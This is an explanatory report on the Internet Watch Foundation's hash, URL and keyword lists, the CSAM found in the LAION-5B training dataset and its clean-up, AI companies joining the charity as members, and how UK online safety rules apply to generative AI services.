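# The Internet Watch Foundation's work with AI companies, training datasets and industry safety measures

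## What the Internet Watch Foundation does and how its lists work

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online, works to get it taken down, and supplies technology companies with data for blocking copies. CSAM here means images and videos of child sexual abuse, including realistic ones made with AI. The charity's analysts run a hotline from an office near Cambridge, where they assess reports from the public and search the web for CSAM themselves.

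The IWF built its lists for internet providers, search engines and social networks. The makers of LAION-5B, a web-scale dataset for training AI models, later used such lists to clean it, and AI developers began to join the charity in 2024. In AI development, training data are the images and text a model learns from. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer; the IWF and the press often call such models "open source". Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it produces.

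### Origins, standing and money

The IWF began in 1996 and grew out of talks between two government departments, the Metropolitan Police, some internet service providers and the Safety Net Foundation, according to Hey's *Internet Watch Foundation Releases 2018 Annual Report*. In 1996, the UK hosted 18% of the world's known CSAM web pages. By 2024, the UK's share of the CSAM that IWF analysts found was below 0.34%, according to the IWF's *Our datasets and services*.

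The organisation became a company limited by guarantee in 1997 and a charity in 2004. It is not a police body, and its *Privacy Notice* cites a memorandum between prosecutors and police chiefs as part of its basis for handling illegal images.

Companies that join the IWF are called Members. The IWF's *Our Members* lists 228 in 2025, compared with 145 in March 2019. Fees depend on a company's sector, staff numbers and revenue. The IWF's *ICO call for views*, a 2023 reply to the UK data regulator, gives annual fees of £1,000 for the smallest firms and up to £80,000 for the largest. The top band in the current list of Members starts above £90,000. The IWF's total income was £7.05 million in the year to March 2025, including £526,320 from government grants, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*.

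An obvious worry about this model is that the industry funds the body that polices it. The IWF's *Trustees’ Report & Financial Statements* (2019) put funding sustainability first among the charity's risks. It also describes some safeguards. Members chose only three of the eleven trustees, and a retired High Court judge led an outside inspection of the hotline every two years. The analysts also apply UK law and sentencing guidelines rather than their own definition of what is criminal.

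### One image, from report to block

The IWF's hotline assesses pages reported by the public and pages its analysts find through their own searches. It assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 as containing or leading to CSAM, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. Most confirmed reports come from the analysts' searches. In 2019, these accounted for 57% of the reports assessed but 86% of those confirmed (IWF, *Trustees' Report*, 2020).

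An analyst opens the page and decides whether the imagery breaks UK law. Age is often hard to judge because an older teenager may look like an adult, and the IWF must be certain that the person is under 18 before it asks for removal. Analysts can use the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), the UK police's national store of CSAM, which may already record the child's identity.

If the image is criminal, an assessor places it in one of the categories that UK courts use in sentencing:

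- Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism or degradation, and sexual activity with an animal.
- Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity.
- Category C covers other indecent images.

The assessor also records details such as the child's estimated age, which let companies map the image to other countries' laws. The IWF's grading software, IntelliGrade, then computes the image's hashes, which are short codes that let a computer compare files without anyone viewing them. A separate quality assurance team reviews assessments. The IWF explains on its page about the CAID work that it runs several hashing algorithms on every image and keeps the image itself so it can add new types of hash later.

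At the same time, the IWF works to have the page removed. If the page is on a UK server, the IWF sends a takedown notice. Otherwise it alerts the hotline in the host country, and if it gets no answer within 24 hours, it can contact the hosting company directly.

The hashes go onto the Hash List, which Members license. A Member's system computes the hash of each file that a user uploads and blocks the upload if the hash is on the list. The IWF controls what goes on the list, and the Member is responsible for using it properly. Under the IWF's *Hash List Global Deployment Audit*, licensees must tell the IWF in which products they scan and at which point. A company that thinks an entry is wrong can appeal to the hotline's director and then to the police.

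### How the Hash List grew

When the IWF (2015) announced the list, it held just under 19,000 hashes, all from category A images in CAID. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo tested it over seven weeks. By the end of 2018 it covered 345,961 images. It began to grow faster in 2021, when Thorn, an international child protection organisation, paid for a team to view and hash two million category A and B images from CAID, according to the IWF's *Taskforce will stop millions of the most severe child sexual abuse images* (2021). At the end of 2025 the list held 3,224,085 hashes, including 175,011 of videos, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. A good part of the list therefore came from police evidence rather than from pages the hotline had found.

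Only 54 Members subscribed to the Hash List in 2025, fewer than a quarter. Some Members have little use for it, since a domain registry or a payment company has few uploads to scan. Firms outside the membership can also use the hashes. The IWF (2025) used Home Office money to launch Image Intercept, a free tool that lets small platforms check uploads against the same hashes. The charity also shares hashes through a platform run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, its American counterpart.

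AI-generated images appear to enter the list the same way as other images, and their classification depends on how realistic they look. In UK law, "indecent images" include pseudo-photographs, according to the glossary of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), so an analyst can grade a realistic AI image A, B or C, like a camera photograph. Cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic pictures fall under a separate law, section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, and the list includes 8,988 of these "prohibited" items.

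By mid-2023 the IWF had acted on a few pages of AI-made images, some of them category A. It told the regulator that its analysts would struggle to tell such images from photographs of real children. Its published breakdown of the Hash List doesn't count AI-made files separately, so the growth figures don't show how much of the increase is AI-made.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

The IWF supplies its hashes in several formats, including MD5, SHA-1 and PhotoDNA. MD5 and SHA-1 are exact hashes, which match only identical copies of a file. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed, is a perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone resizes or re-saves the picture.

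MD5 turns a file into a 128-bit hash, usually written as 32 characters. If someone saves a photograph again at slightly lower quality, it looks the same, but the bytes in the file change. On average, about half of the 128 bits in the new hash will differ from the old one, as many as would be expected between two unrelated files. Similarly, the MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with 9e107d9d, but with a full stop added it starts with e4d909c2. An exact match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical, but a mismatch is almost no evidence of whether they show the same picture.

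A perceptual hash works from the picture instead of the bytes. PhotoDNA is more elaborate than the following method, but a simple 64-bit version shows the principle:

1. Shrink the lighthouse photograph to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. Compute the average brightness of the 64 squares. Say it is 118, on a scale from 0 to 255.
3. Write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.

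Suppose the grid's average brightness is 118 and the squares in one row have brightness 201, 196, 183, 119, 112, 90, 64 and 52. The row becomes 11110000. Re-saving the photograph changes the values to 200, 197, 183, 117, 113, 90, 65 and 52 but leaves the average at 118. The row is now 11100000, because the fourth square was just above the average and is now just below it. If two more bits flip elsewhere in the grid, the old and new hashes differ in 3 of their 64 bits. A system that accepts up to 5 differing bits will report a match.

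A looser threshold produces more false matches. If unrelated photographs produced random 64-bit codes, then with a threshold of 5 bits about one innocent picture in 700,000 would match something on a list of 3.2 million entries. At 10 bits it would be about 3 in every 100, which is too many for any large platform. Real photographs aren't random. Many have a bright sky over dark ground, so a code this crude would produce even more false matches. Working systems use longer codes for this reason.

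Both types of hash work by comparing a file with entries already on the list, so neither can recognise a new image until an analyst has assessed it. The IWF said in 2015 that human grading "will always be necessary for new images". This limit matters more with AI, because a model can generate any number of new images. Hash matching also requires access to the file, and the IWF said in its 2023 reply that platforms had no technical way to use its tools inside end-to-end encrypted messages.

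### The URL List and the Keywords List

The URL List contains the addresses of web pages where analysts have confirmed CSAM. It is a stopgap until the pages are taken down, and most of them are hosted outside the UK. Analysts check the list daily and update it twice a day, removing dead pages so that Members don't block legitimate content that replaces them. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, 260,699 addresses appeared on the list during 2025, with an average of 6,923 on it at any one time. A separate list covers pages of non-photographic material, which is legal in many countries.

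BT, for example, uses the URL List as a Member by downloading the latest version, blocking customers' requests for any page on it, and displaying a warning. In 2015 BT counted an average of 36,738 such requests a day, a figure that IICSA published. This is a count of requests rather than people, and the IWF has cautioned that bots and crawlers may account for some of the traffic in a similar count from 2020.

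The licence limits what a company may do with the addresses. Facebook began discussing the URL List in 2014 and still had not adopted it by May 2019. Susie Hargreaves, then the IWF's chief executive, told the inquiry that Facebook had at first wanted to use the list for monitoring, which is not a designated use. The company reached an agreement with the IWF in September 2019.

The Keywords List collects words, phrases and codes that offenders use to refer to CSAM. Members use it to filter searches, moderate chat and pick out files or domains that need a closer look. A keyword match is only grounds for suspicion, whereas each hash on the Hash List represents a specific image that a person has judged criminal. Some keywords are slang, and some have a quite different meaning when translated into English. Deleting every message that contains one would catch innocent people, so somebody has to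 consider who used the term, where they used it and what words surround it.

Analysts must test each term before adding it to the list, which slows the list's growth. In May 2019 the list had just under 500 terms, and another 8,500 candidates were waiting because the IWF lacked the staff to assess them. By 2023 the list had more than 8,000 terms.

An adult site that is an IWF member showed a chatbot to UK users who searched for any of 28,000 terms, taken from the IWF's list and the site owner's own list. The chatbot offered them a route to help with their behaviour without accusing them, which suits the uncertainty about what they were looking for. It appeared 175,000 times in its first month.

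### Are hashes personal data?

Data protection law once restricted the sharing of hashes from CAID, the police database. Hargreaves told IICSA in 2019 that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, had classified hashes as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. As a result, the IWF could give CAID hashes to six American companies but not to any British company. The inquiry distinguished these hashes from the IWF's own list.

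The inquiry did not explain the ICO's reasoning. Presumably, it was that the law protects information about identifiable people, and a hash in a police database may lead to a picture of a child whom the police have identified.

The restriction had evidently stopped mattering by June 2021, when the IWF announced that it would send the hashes of two million CAID images to technology companies worldwide. The IWF did not explain what had changed, and the UK Government's *Government response to the Internet Report* (2020), the official reply to the inquiry, had not mentioned the dispute. When the ICO asked organisations in 2023 where data protection law on content moderation needed clarifying, the IWF raised European privacy rules and encrypted messaging. It also told the ICO about the CAID programme, but did not raise hashes. The UK Government's *Child abuse image database (CAID)* (2024) described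 the sharing of CAID data with industry through the IWF as routine.

None of these documents records a decision that hashes are not personal data. In its privacy notice, the IWF leaves the question open and relies on substantial public interest as its legal ground to the extent that the material is personal data. The parties most likely found a lawful basis for sharing the hashes without deciding whether they are personal data.

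## The LAION-5B dataset: the 2023 finding and the 2024 clean-up

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION), a German non-profit, assembled it in 2022. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that LAION's founder wanted to stop a handful of powerful companies from controlling AI. Stability AI, a London start-up, funded the work and trained image generators on parts of the dataset. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that some of the links led to CSAM, and LAION spent much of 2024 removing them using hashes from the IWF and others.

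LAION distributed LAION-5B as a list of image addresses and descriptions, without the images themselves. It took these from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and used a model to discard pairs in which the description didn't fit the image. Developers who train on the dataset download the list and then fetch the images from the sites that host them. A developer who fetched the full set in 2023 would almost certainly have downloaded illegal files.

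LAION had tried to keep such links out by using a model to compare each image with a set of words for unwanted content. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of the words made little sense, since being under age, for example, is a legal concept that an image model doesn't really learn. LAION's lead engineer admitted in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it.

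### The Stanford study

Thiel began work in September 2023, after an outside researcher had failed to get anyone to act on another suspicious caption. US law does not allow most institutions, including Stanford, to view CSAM, so Thiel needed a way to check the images without looking at them. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service could do this, but by default it accepted only five queries a second. At that rate, 5.8 billion links would take about 37 years. Thiel instead checked hundreds of thousands of links that seemed likeliest to be illegal:

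1. He sent each link to PhotoDNA, which fetched the image and compared its perceptual hash with those of known CSAM.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which runs Canada's hotline and may lawfully view such images. Its staff confirmed the real ones and rejected mistakes.
3. He used the confirmed images to choose further candidates from the dataset and ran those through PhotoDNA too.
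4. He ran images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise through a classifier from Thorn, which estimates whether a new image is CSAM, and C3P looked at the highest-scoring ones.
5. He compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a database from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

This produced 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) calls this figure a significant undercount. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, although they might have worked when developers trained models on them. He told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what he had found.

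Thiel was more cautious about the effect on models. Researchers had assumed that image generators could produce CSAM by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Thiel thought the real abuse images probably had some additional influence, particularly when an image appeared many times, but he didn't measure it.

### LAION's withdrawal and its earlier work with the IWF

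LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) said it was "currently working with" the IWF to identify and remove suspected illegal content. It went further in a comment quoted in Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images*, saying it worked with the IWF and others "to continually monitor and validate links".

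LAION doesn't seem to have explained what this work consisted of, and the IWF does not appear to have made a statement about the finding in December 2023. Probably no one had checked the whole dataset against the Hash List. LAION had held exact hashes of the images since early 2023, but the first delivery of IWF hashes in its clean-up log is dated 22 February 2024. In *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), published two months before the finding, the IWF had also asked the UK government to consider extending the charity's remit so that it could scrutinise training datasets, so presumably it didn't think it could already do so. "Continually monitor" therefore looks like an overstatement, though the evidence doesn't rule out all cooperation, since LAION and the IWF may have discussed filters or individual links.

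LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can fix the problem. Thiel had already told 404 Media in December that he hadn't contacted LAION before the release, and that he didn't intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". Stanford does not appear to have answered the later complaint directly.

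The complaint is partly justified, because LAION took the dataset down as soon as it heard, and an earlier warning would probably have stopped some downloads. However, the images were on other people's servers, and Stanford had reported their addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which could pursue their removal. A warning to LAION also could not have recalled the copies that developers already had.

### Matching the dataset against the lists

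LAION first hoped to have the dataset back online in the second half of January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. LAION did not release the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, until 30 August. It has about 5.5 billion links.

The clean-up relied on MD5 and SHA-1 hashes that LAION had originally computed in early 2023 so that users could check whether a linked file had changed. An attacker could exploit such changes to plant harmful training data. LAION could compare the same hashes with the lists of known CSAM without opening any links.

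| Date in 2024 | Source of hashes | Number of hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 22 February | IWF, first list | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, fuller list | 2.2 million | 18 |
| 24 April | Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The IWF's 18 matches include the original 11 and one match on a web address. The final figures for the three organisations add up to 2,861, but many links matched more than one list, and LAION removed 2,236 in all. The IWF's list accounted for less than 1% of these. Even if LAION had checked every link against that list before publishing the dataset, almost all of the 2,236 would have remained.

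C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but matched 63 times as many links, so length explains only part of the difference. LAION gives no explanation, so the following reasons are inferences.

Much of the IWF's list came from police evidence. A copy on a suspect's computer may differ in size or compression from the copy on a website, in which case exact matching fails. C3P runs Project Arachnid, which searches the web for known CSAM, so its list probably contains many web copies of the same picture, each with its own MD5 hash.

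C3P's staff had also validated Stanford's matches in 2023. If they added those images to their list before March 2024, some of the 1,129 matches repeat the Stanford finding. Matches to Stanford's own hashes have the same problem, because those hashes presumably came largely from suspected items in LAION-5B. Their high match rate doesn't mean that Stanford's list of 3,114 hashes would work better than the IWF's on another dataset.

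The IWF's perceptual hashes could have detected altered copies, but LAION had only exact hashes to compare them with. Computing perceptual hashes would have meant downloading the images, including the illegal ones. The IWF's analysts may therefore have assessed far more of the images than the 18 matches suggest.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P in July 2024. It also said the figure refuted claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. It reasoned that the lists covered everything the two organisations knew of, and that many of the matching links must be dead because child protection groups work to get such pages removed.

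Probably far fewer than 2,236 of the links still work. But exact hashes miss altered copies, so the figure isn't a strict upper bound even for known pictures.

Stanford's 3,114 hashes produced 1,714 matches, so at least 1,400 of them matched nothing. If they were hashes of suspected items in LAION-5B, as the similar count of 3,226 suspected items suggests, exact matching missed a large share of what Stanford had flagged. Some may have been missed because websites re-saved the images between LAION's hashing in early 2023 and Stanford's work that autumn. Not all of the flagged items were necessarily illegal, though, so the missed ones can't simply be added to the total.

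No list covers images that analysts have never assessed. Links that died before early 2023 are another gap, because LAION presumably had no file left to hash. A model trained in 2022 could still have learned from those images. The figure of 2,236 is best read as a count of exact matches. The number of links to real CSAM could be lower, because some were dead, or higher, because the method missed others.

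Re-LAION-5B is probably cleaner than one would infer from the match figures alone. LAION also removed about 65 million links flagged using a classifier together with keywords from child protection organisations, and about 176 million in a stricter version. This must have caught at least some altered or unassessed images. It also hid the 2,236 links among millions of harmless ones, which addressed Thiel's fear that a published record of the removals would serve as a directory of CSAM.

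### The cost of false alarms

Perceptual hashing would find more altered copies, but over billions of images even a very low error rate adds up. Suppose that a system wrongly matches one innocent image in a million. For a dataset of 5.8 billion images:

5,800,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5,800 false alarms

If the system also found 2,236 real items, it would flag 8,036 images, and only 28% of them would be CSAM.

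The false alarms hardly matter when cleaning a dataset. A builder can drop all 8,036 images without anyone viewing them, and losing 5,800 harmless pictures out of 5.8 billion makes no difference to training. False alarms matter much more if the builder wants to count or report the CSAM, because someone with legal authority then has to look at the images. Twelve IWF analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing 11,108 images for the organisation's 2023 report, or about 127 an hour. At that speed, 8,036 images would take about 63 hours. But one false match in 10,000 would produce 580,000 false alarms, which would take more than 4,500 hours to assess.

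In 2025, Amazon found suspected child sexual abuse material in its AI training data and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of hash matches, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon said it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". It removed the content before training, but its reports included so little about where the files came from that NCMEC called them "inactionable".

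The reports also confused the public. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which Amazon ticked 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and journalists and politicians took the resulting total as evidence of a huge volume of AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon later said none of the material it reported was AI-generated. A loose threshold was sensible for filtering training data, but poorly suited to automatic reports that another organisation has to follow up.

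### Advice to dataset builders, and later finds

LAION concluded that filters alone could not keep CSAM out of web-scale datasets. It advised anyone building such a dataset to obtain hash lists from organisations such as the IWF and C3P, and proposed a shared scheme to give researchers access to those lists. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had already recommended checking future datasets against known lists of CSAM.

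The best time to screen for known CSAM is while assembling the dataset. The builder already has to process each image to check whether the caption fits, so it can compute a perceptual hash at the same time. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all known CSAM at that stage with help from a child safety organisation. That is too optimistic for exact hashes from a single list, given how little the IWF's list matched. It is more plausible for perceptual hashes from several organisations, though these can also miss heavily altered copies.

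Large developers have since followed at least part of the advice. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all said in January 2026 that they search their training data for CSAM. According to The Star, Google and OpenAI had found and reported suspected material, while Anthropic said it had made no such reports. Thorn also said that requests for help with cleaning datasets had risen sharply over the previous year.

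Smaller academic datasets can have the same problem. In October 2025 C3P announced it had found nearly 680 images of known or suspected CSAM or other harmful material depicting minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images. Researchers used NudeNet to build tools that detect nudity, including for content moderation. According to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, more than 120 of the images showed known victims.

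This is about one image in 1,000, compared with one matching link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The gap is partly because NudeNet contains mostly explicit images, while LAION-5B covers the web at large. C3P also had the actual files and could review them by hand, whereas LAION had only exact hashes. However, C3P did not search NudeNet for abuse images it did not already know about.

C3P identified more than 250 academic works that had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. It looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. NudeNet had been available on its host website since June 2019, and the identified images were no longer available there by the time C3P published its findings.

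## AI developers as members, 2024 to 2026

Stability AI, which had funded LAION-5B and trained image generators on parts of it, joined the IWF in July 2024, while LAION was still cleaning the dataset. Four other AI developers joined during 2025. Most Members don't subscribe to the Hash List, so joining is weak evidence that a developer checks anything against it. Most of these companies have said very little about what they do.

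### What each company said

Ella Irwin, Stability AI's senior vice president of integrity, said that integrating the IWF's tools would strengthen the company's existing safeguards, according to the IWF (2024). She also said that experts the charity had introduced to the company had already helped it develop safer products. The IWF mentioned the Hash List as one of the tools Stability AI could now use, though Irwin did not name a specific list.

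Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes text-to-image models, joined on 26 March 2025. The IWF (2025) again cited the Hash List as an example of what the new Member could use. The company's chief executive, Robin Rombach, promised to "continue implementing industry-leading solutions" but did not name any.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere also joined in 2025, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*, which gives no exact dates. In its statement for the IWF website, OpenAI mentions two other industry efforts on child safety but none of the IWF's lists. Anthropic told the IWF that membership helps it safeguard its systems, and thanked the charity for its "expertise and services" without saying which services it uses. The IWF's account of Cohere's membership doesn't specify the services used either.

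EverAI, which runs AI companion platforms, became an Associate Member on 1 April 2026, the first company of its kind to do so, according to the IWF. Associate Members also include several adult sites. EverAI uses the Keywords List to refine the language model that moderates its platform, according to the IWF's *Associate Members*. It seems to be the only AI company that has publicly said which IWF list it uses for a particular task.

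Cinder, which sells content moderation software, joined the IWF in August 2026. The IWF (2026) said Cinder's customers could use its hashes, web addresses and keywords inside the software, provided they were also IWF Members. Cinder doesn't develop the kind of model discussed here, but such software could save an AI company the work of building its own connection to the IWF's lists.

Google, Microsoft and Facebook, some of the largest AI developers, all tested the IWF's Hash List in 2015, long before they released image generators. However, a company could scan every picture posted to its social network without scanning those that users give to its chatbot, so a long relationship with the IWF is weak evidence of how a company protects its AI products.

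### The 2024 pledge

Several of these companies had already made more detailed promises elsewhere. Anthropic signed child safety commitments for generative AI in April 2024, according to its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025). Thorn had organised the commitments with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology. Stability AI also adopted them, and OpenAI describes itself as a longstanding supporter of their principles.

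Under the version in Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company agreed to:

- avoid training data with a known risk of containing CSAM, and detect, remove and report any that it finds
- stress-test its models during development, within the limits of the law
- look for abusive content in both what users put in and what the models produce
- add a child safety section to the documentation for its models
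- publish a transparency report every year from 2025.

None of these commitments specifies whose hashes a company should use. The pledge also makes it hard to tell what difference IWF membership made, because a safeguard a Member describes today may be one it promised before joining. Companies can also get IWF hashes without joining, through NCMEC's platform. OpenAI works with NCMEC, which contributed to OpenAI's plan for strengthening child protection in the United States, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*.

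### Where a developer can use the lists

An AI developer could apply the lists when it gathers training data, when a user uploads a picture or types a prompt, when the model produces an image, and when the system fetches a web page.

The IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*, a page aimed at potential Members, says that the Hash List can help stop known CSAM from being used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic say they search their training data, but neither seems to have said whether it uses the IWF's hashes. The best public evidence of how well this works is still the LAION clean-up, where the IWF's list found very little, although a developer that downloads the images could also use perceptual hashes.

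Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot check uploads, prompts or outputs once people run a model on their own computers. Stability AI built its business on such models. For the versions people download, it can use the Hash List only before release.

Checking uploads is close to what the IWF designed the Hash List to do. If a user asks a chatbot to describe a picture, or an image generator to edit one, the service can refuse if the picture is on the list. This is useful even to a company whose models only produce text. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Claude did not generate images or videos, but users could still upload images to it. The IWF recommends this check to AI companies, and Stability AI's pledge to detect abusive content in inputs would cover it. The check can't protect a child whose ordinary photograph someone wants to misuse,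 because that photograph is legal and not on the list.

The Keywords List could help a company screen prompts. No company could have a person read every prompt that contains a listed word, but a language model can check the surrounding text in far more prompts than people can, which is presumably why EverAI combines the list with a language model. EverAI hasn't published figures on whether the list improved its moderation. The list may also work less well on requests for new images, because its terms come from the ways offenders refer to existing material.

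The IWF also tells AI companies that they can block web pages known to show CSAM. This would make sense for a chatbot that searches the web, or for a crawler that collects training data. None of the five developers seems to have said that it does this. The current URL List would be less useful for checking an old web archive, because the IWF removes dead pages from it. A developer training on pages saved in 2021 would need the list as it stood in 2021. These removals may help to explain why LAION found only one match on a web address.

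No outside body seems to have confirmed how any of the five developers uses the IWF's lists. None appears to have disclosed which list it uses, and where, in a transparency report or system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The IWF probably knows more than the public does, because licensees must give it information about their scanning.

The IWF gave Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, almost 2,000 cryptocurrency addresses, and Coinbase closed more than 1,100 accounts as a result. Similar evidence is missing for AI developers. It might include the number of uploads a developer had blocked using the Hash List.

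### New images have no hash

Hash matching is weakest when a developer wants to check what its model produces, because a newly generated image isn't on any list. Suppose someone generates an illegal image on Monday and posts it online. A member of the public reports it on Wednesday, and an IWF analyst grades it on Thursday. Companies that use the Hash List can then block copies, but a hash check could not have stopped the model from producing the image on Monday. It also wouldn't stop the same person from generating a new one on Friday.

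Checking outputs against perceptual hashes would catch near-exact copies of known images, which models sometimes produce when an image appeared many times in their training data. To catch anything else, a developer needs a classifier, like the one Thiel used on LAION-5B. Classifiers miss some abuse images and wrongly flag some innocent ones. If a service produced ten million innocent images a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would block 1,000 of them, which is tolerable if the user only has to try again.

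The IWF aims to act earlier by keeping known images out of training data and uploads. Offenders have used pictures of real victims to make more, so keeping those pictures out of AI systems spares the victims some further abuse, even if it doesn't stop new images from being made.

Screening training data against the Hash List would be much less effective at removing a model's ability to produce CSAM. Stability AI acknowledges in its version of the pledge that some models can combine adult sexual content with non-sexual pictures of children. The Hash List can't prevent this because both kinds of picture may be legal. Companies that sign the pledge therefore commit to keeping the two kinds apart in the training data for image, video and audio models. This is harder than matching hashes because companies must sort legal images by subject and may have to give up a lot of useful data.

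In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. The total doesn't show how many of those images came from members' models, so it can't be used to judge whether membership has helped.

### Image Intercept

In July 2025, the IWF began testing Image Intercept, its free tool for checking uploads, with Videntifier, a member that makes image-matching software. The tool supports exact and perceptual hashes as well as descriptor-based ones, which record many separate visual details of a picture.

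By the end of 2025 the service had processed more than 12.5 million images and videos and found over 16,000 matches, about one for every 780 files. The rate is high, but the matches could come from many people uploading different images or from a few people repeatedly trying to upload the same files. One or two badly affected platforms could also account for most of the matches.

The IWF designed Image Intercept for start-ups and growing companies that host user content. A small company with an AI photo editor could presumably use it to check the pictures people upload. The IWF doesn't present it as a tool for scanning training data.

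### Does taking fees compromise the IWF?

The AI companies now pay the IWF, a charity that also comments publicly on the harm their technology does. Outside inspections and a board that Members mostly don't choose give it some protection from pressure by any one Member. It also doesn't depend on any single AI company's money. A Member paying £90,000, the minimum in the top fee band, would provide about 1.3% of the charity's income, and five such Members would provide about 6.4%. The IWF doesn't seem to have published what each AI developer pays.

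These safeguards mostly protect decisions about individual images and do less to ensure that the IWF speaks frankly about a Member's products. When the IWF welcomed Stability AI in July 2024, it did not mention that the company had trained models on parts of LAION-5B, even though the IWF had supplied hashes for the dataset's clean-up a few months earlier. Organisations rarely criticise a new partner in a press release, but anyone who read only the announcement would have missed a highly relevant fact.

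The way the IWF sells membership to AI companies is a bigger concern. It tells them that joining will help to "demonstrate that you're a legitimate and ethical Generative AI model provider", and that they can use its logo to stand out from competitors and their membership to assure customers that their brand is "safe and legal". The IWF shouldn't make that promise based on membership alone, since a company can join without using the Hash List, and even one that uses it may sell a model that produces CSAM.

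The IWF has spoken openly about its disagreement with Facebook over the URL List, and it campaigns for rules that its Members might find costly. In November 2026 its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, welcomed new duties on platforms and said there was "more work to be done", according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). In particular, she welcomed measures on previously unknown CSAM and on end-to-end encrypted services, both of which will require large technology companies to do more than match known images.

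There is little sign that fees have stopped the IWF from speaking out on policy. It is harder to find cases where it has publicly assessed the safeguards of an AI developer that pays it. Publishing which AI Members use which lists would partly answer the objection about fees and make the logo more informative.

### Do Ofcom's hash-matching rules cover generative AI?

In an earlier account, *How we work with companies*, the IWF said it expected the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 to bring in more Members. Under the Act, online services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice with measures companies can take to comply. According to SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, Ofcom's first code on illegal content, in December 2024, recommended hash and URL matching for CSAM on user-to-user services, where people can share content with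 each other.

On 16 November 2026 the government put a wider set of measures before Parliament. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Murray (2026), explained that Ofcom now recommends hash matching for more services, including pornography sites where users share content. It also recommends that relevant services ban users who "generate, share or upload" CSAM and use technology to find previously unidentified CSAM. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes, so they can't apply before mid-January 2027.

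Whether the Online Safety Act's duties apply to a generative AI service depends mainly on how people use it, rather than on the model behind it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornography. A service becomes user-to-user if people can share the chatbot's text or images with other users, talk to it in a group, or publish their own chatbots, according to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK’s Online Safety Act*.

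| Type of AI service | Does the Act cover it? | Does CSAM hash matching apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator with a gallery where users share pictures | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Possibly, depending on the code's criteria |
| Companion app where users publish their own chatbots | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Possibly, if users can share images |
| One-to-one chatbot that searches several websites | Yes, as a search service | Apparently not |
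| One-to-one generator that can produce pornography | Yes, and it must check users' ages | Apparently not |
| One-to-one chatbot with no web search or pornography | No | No |

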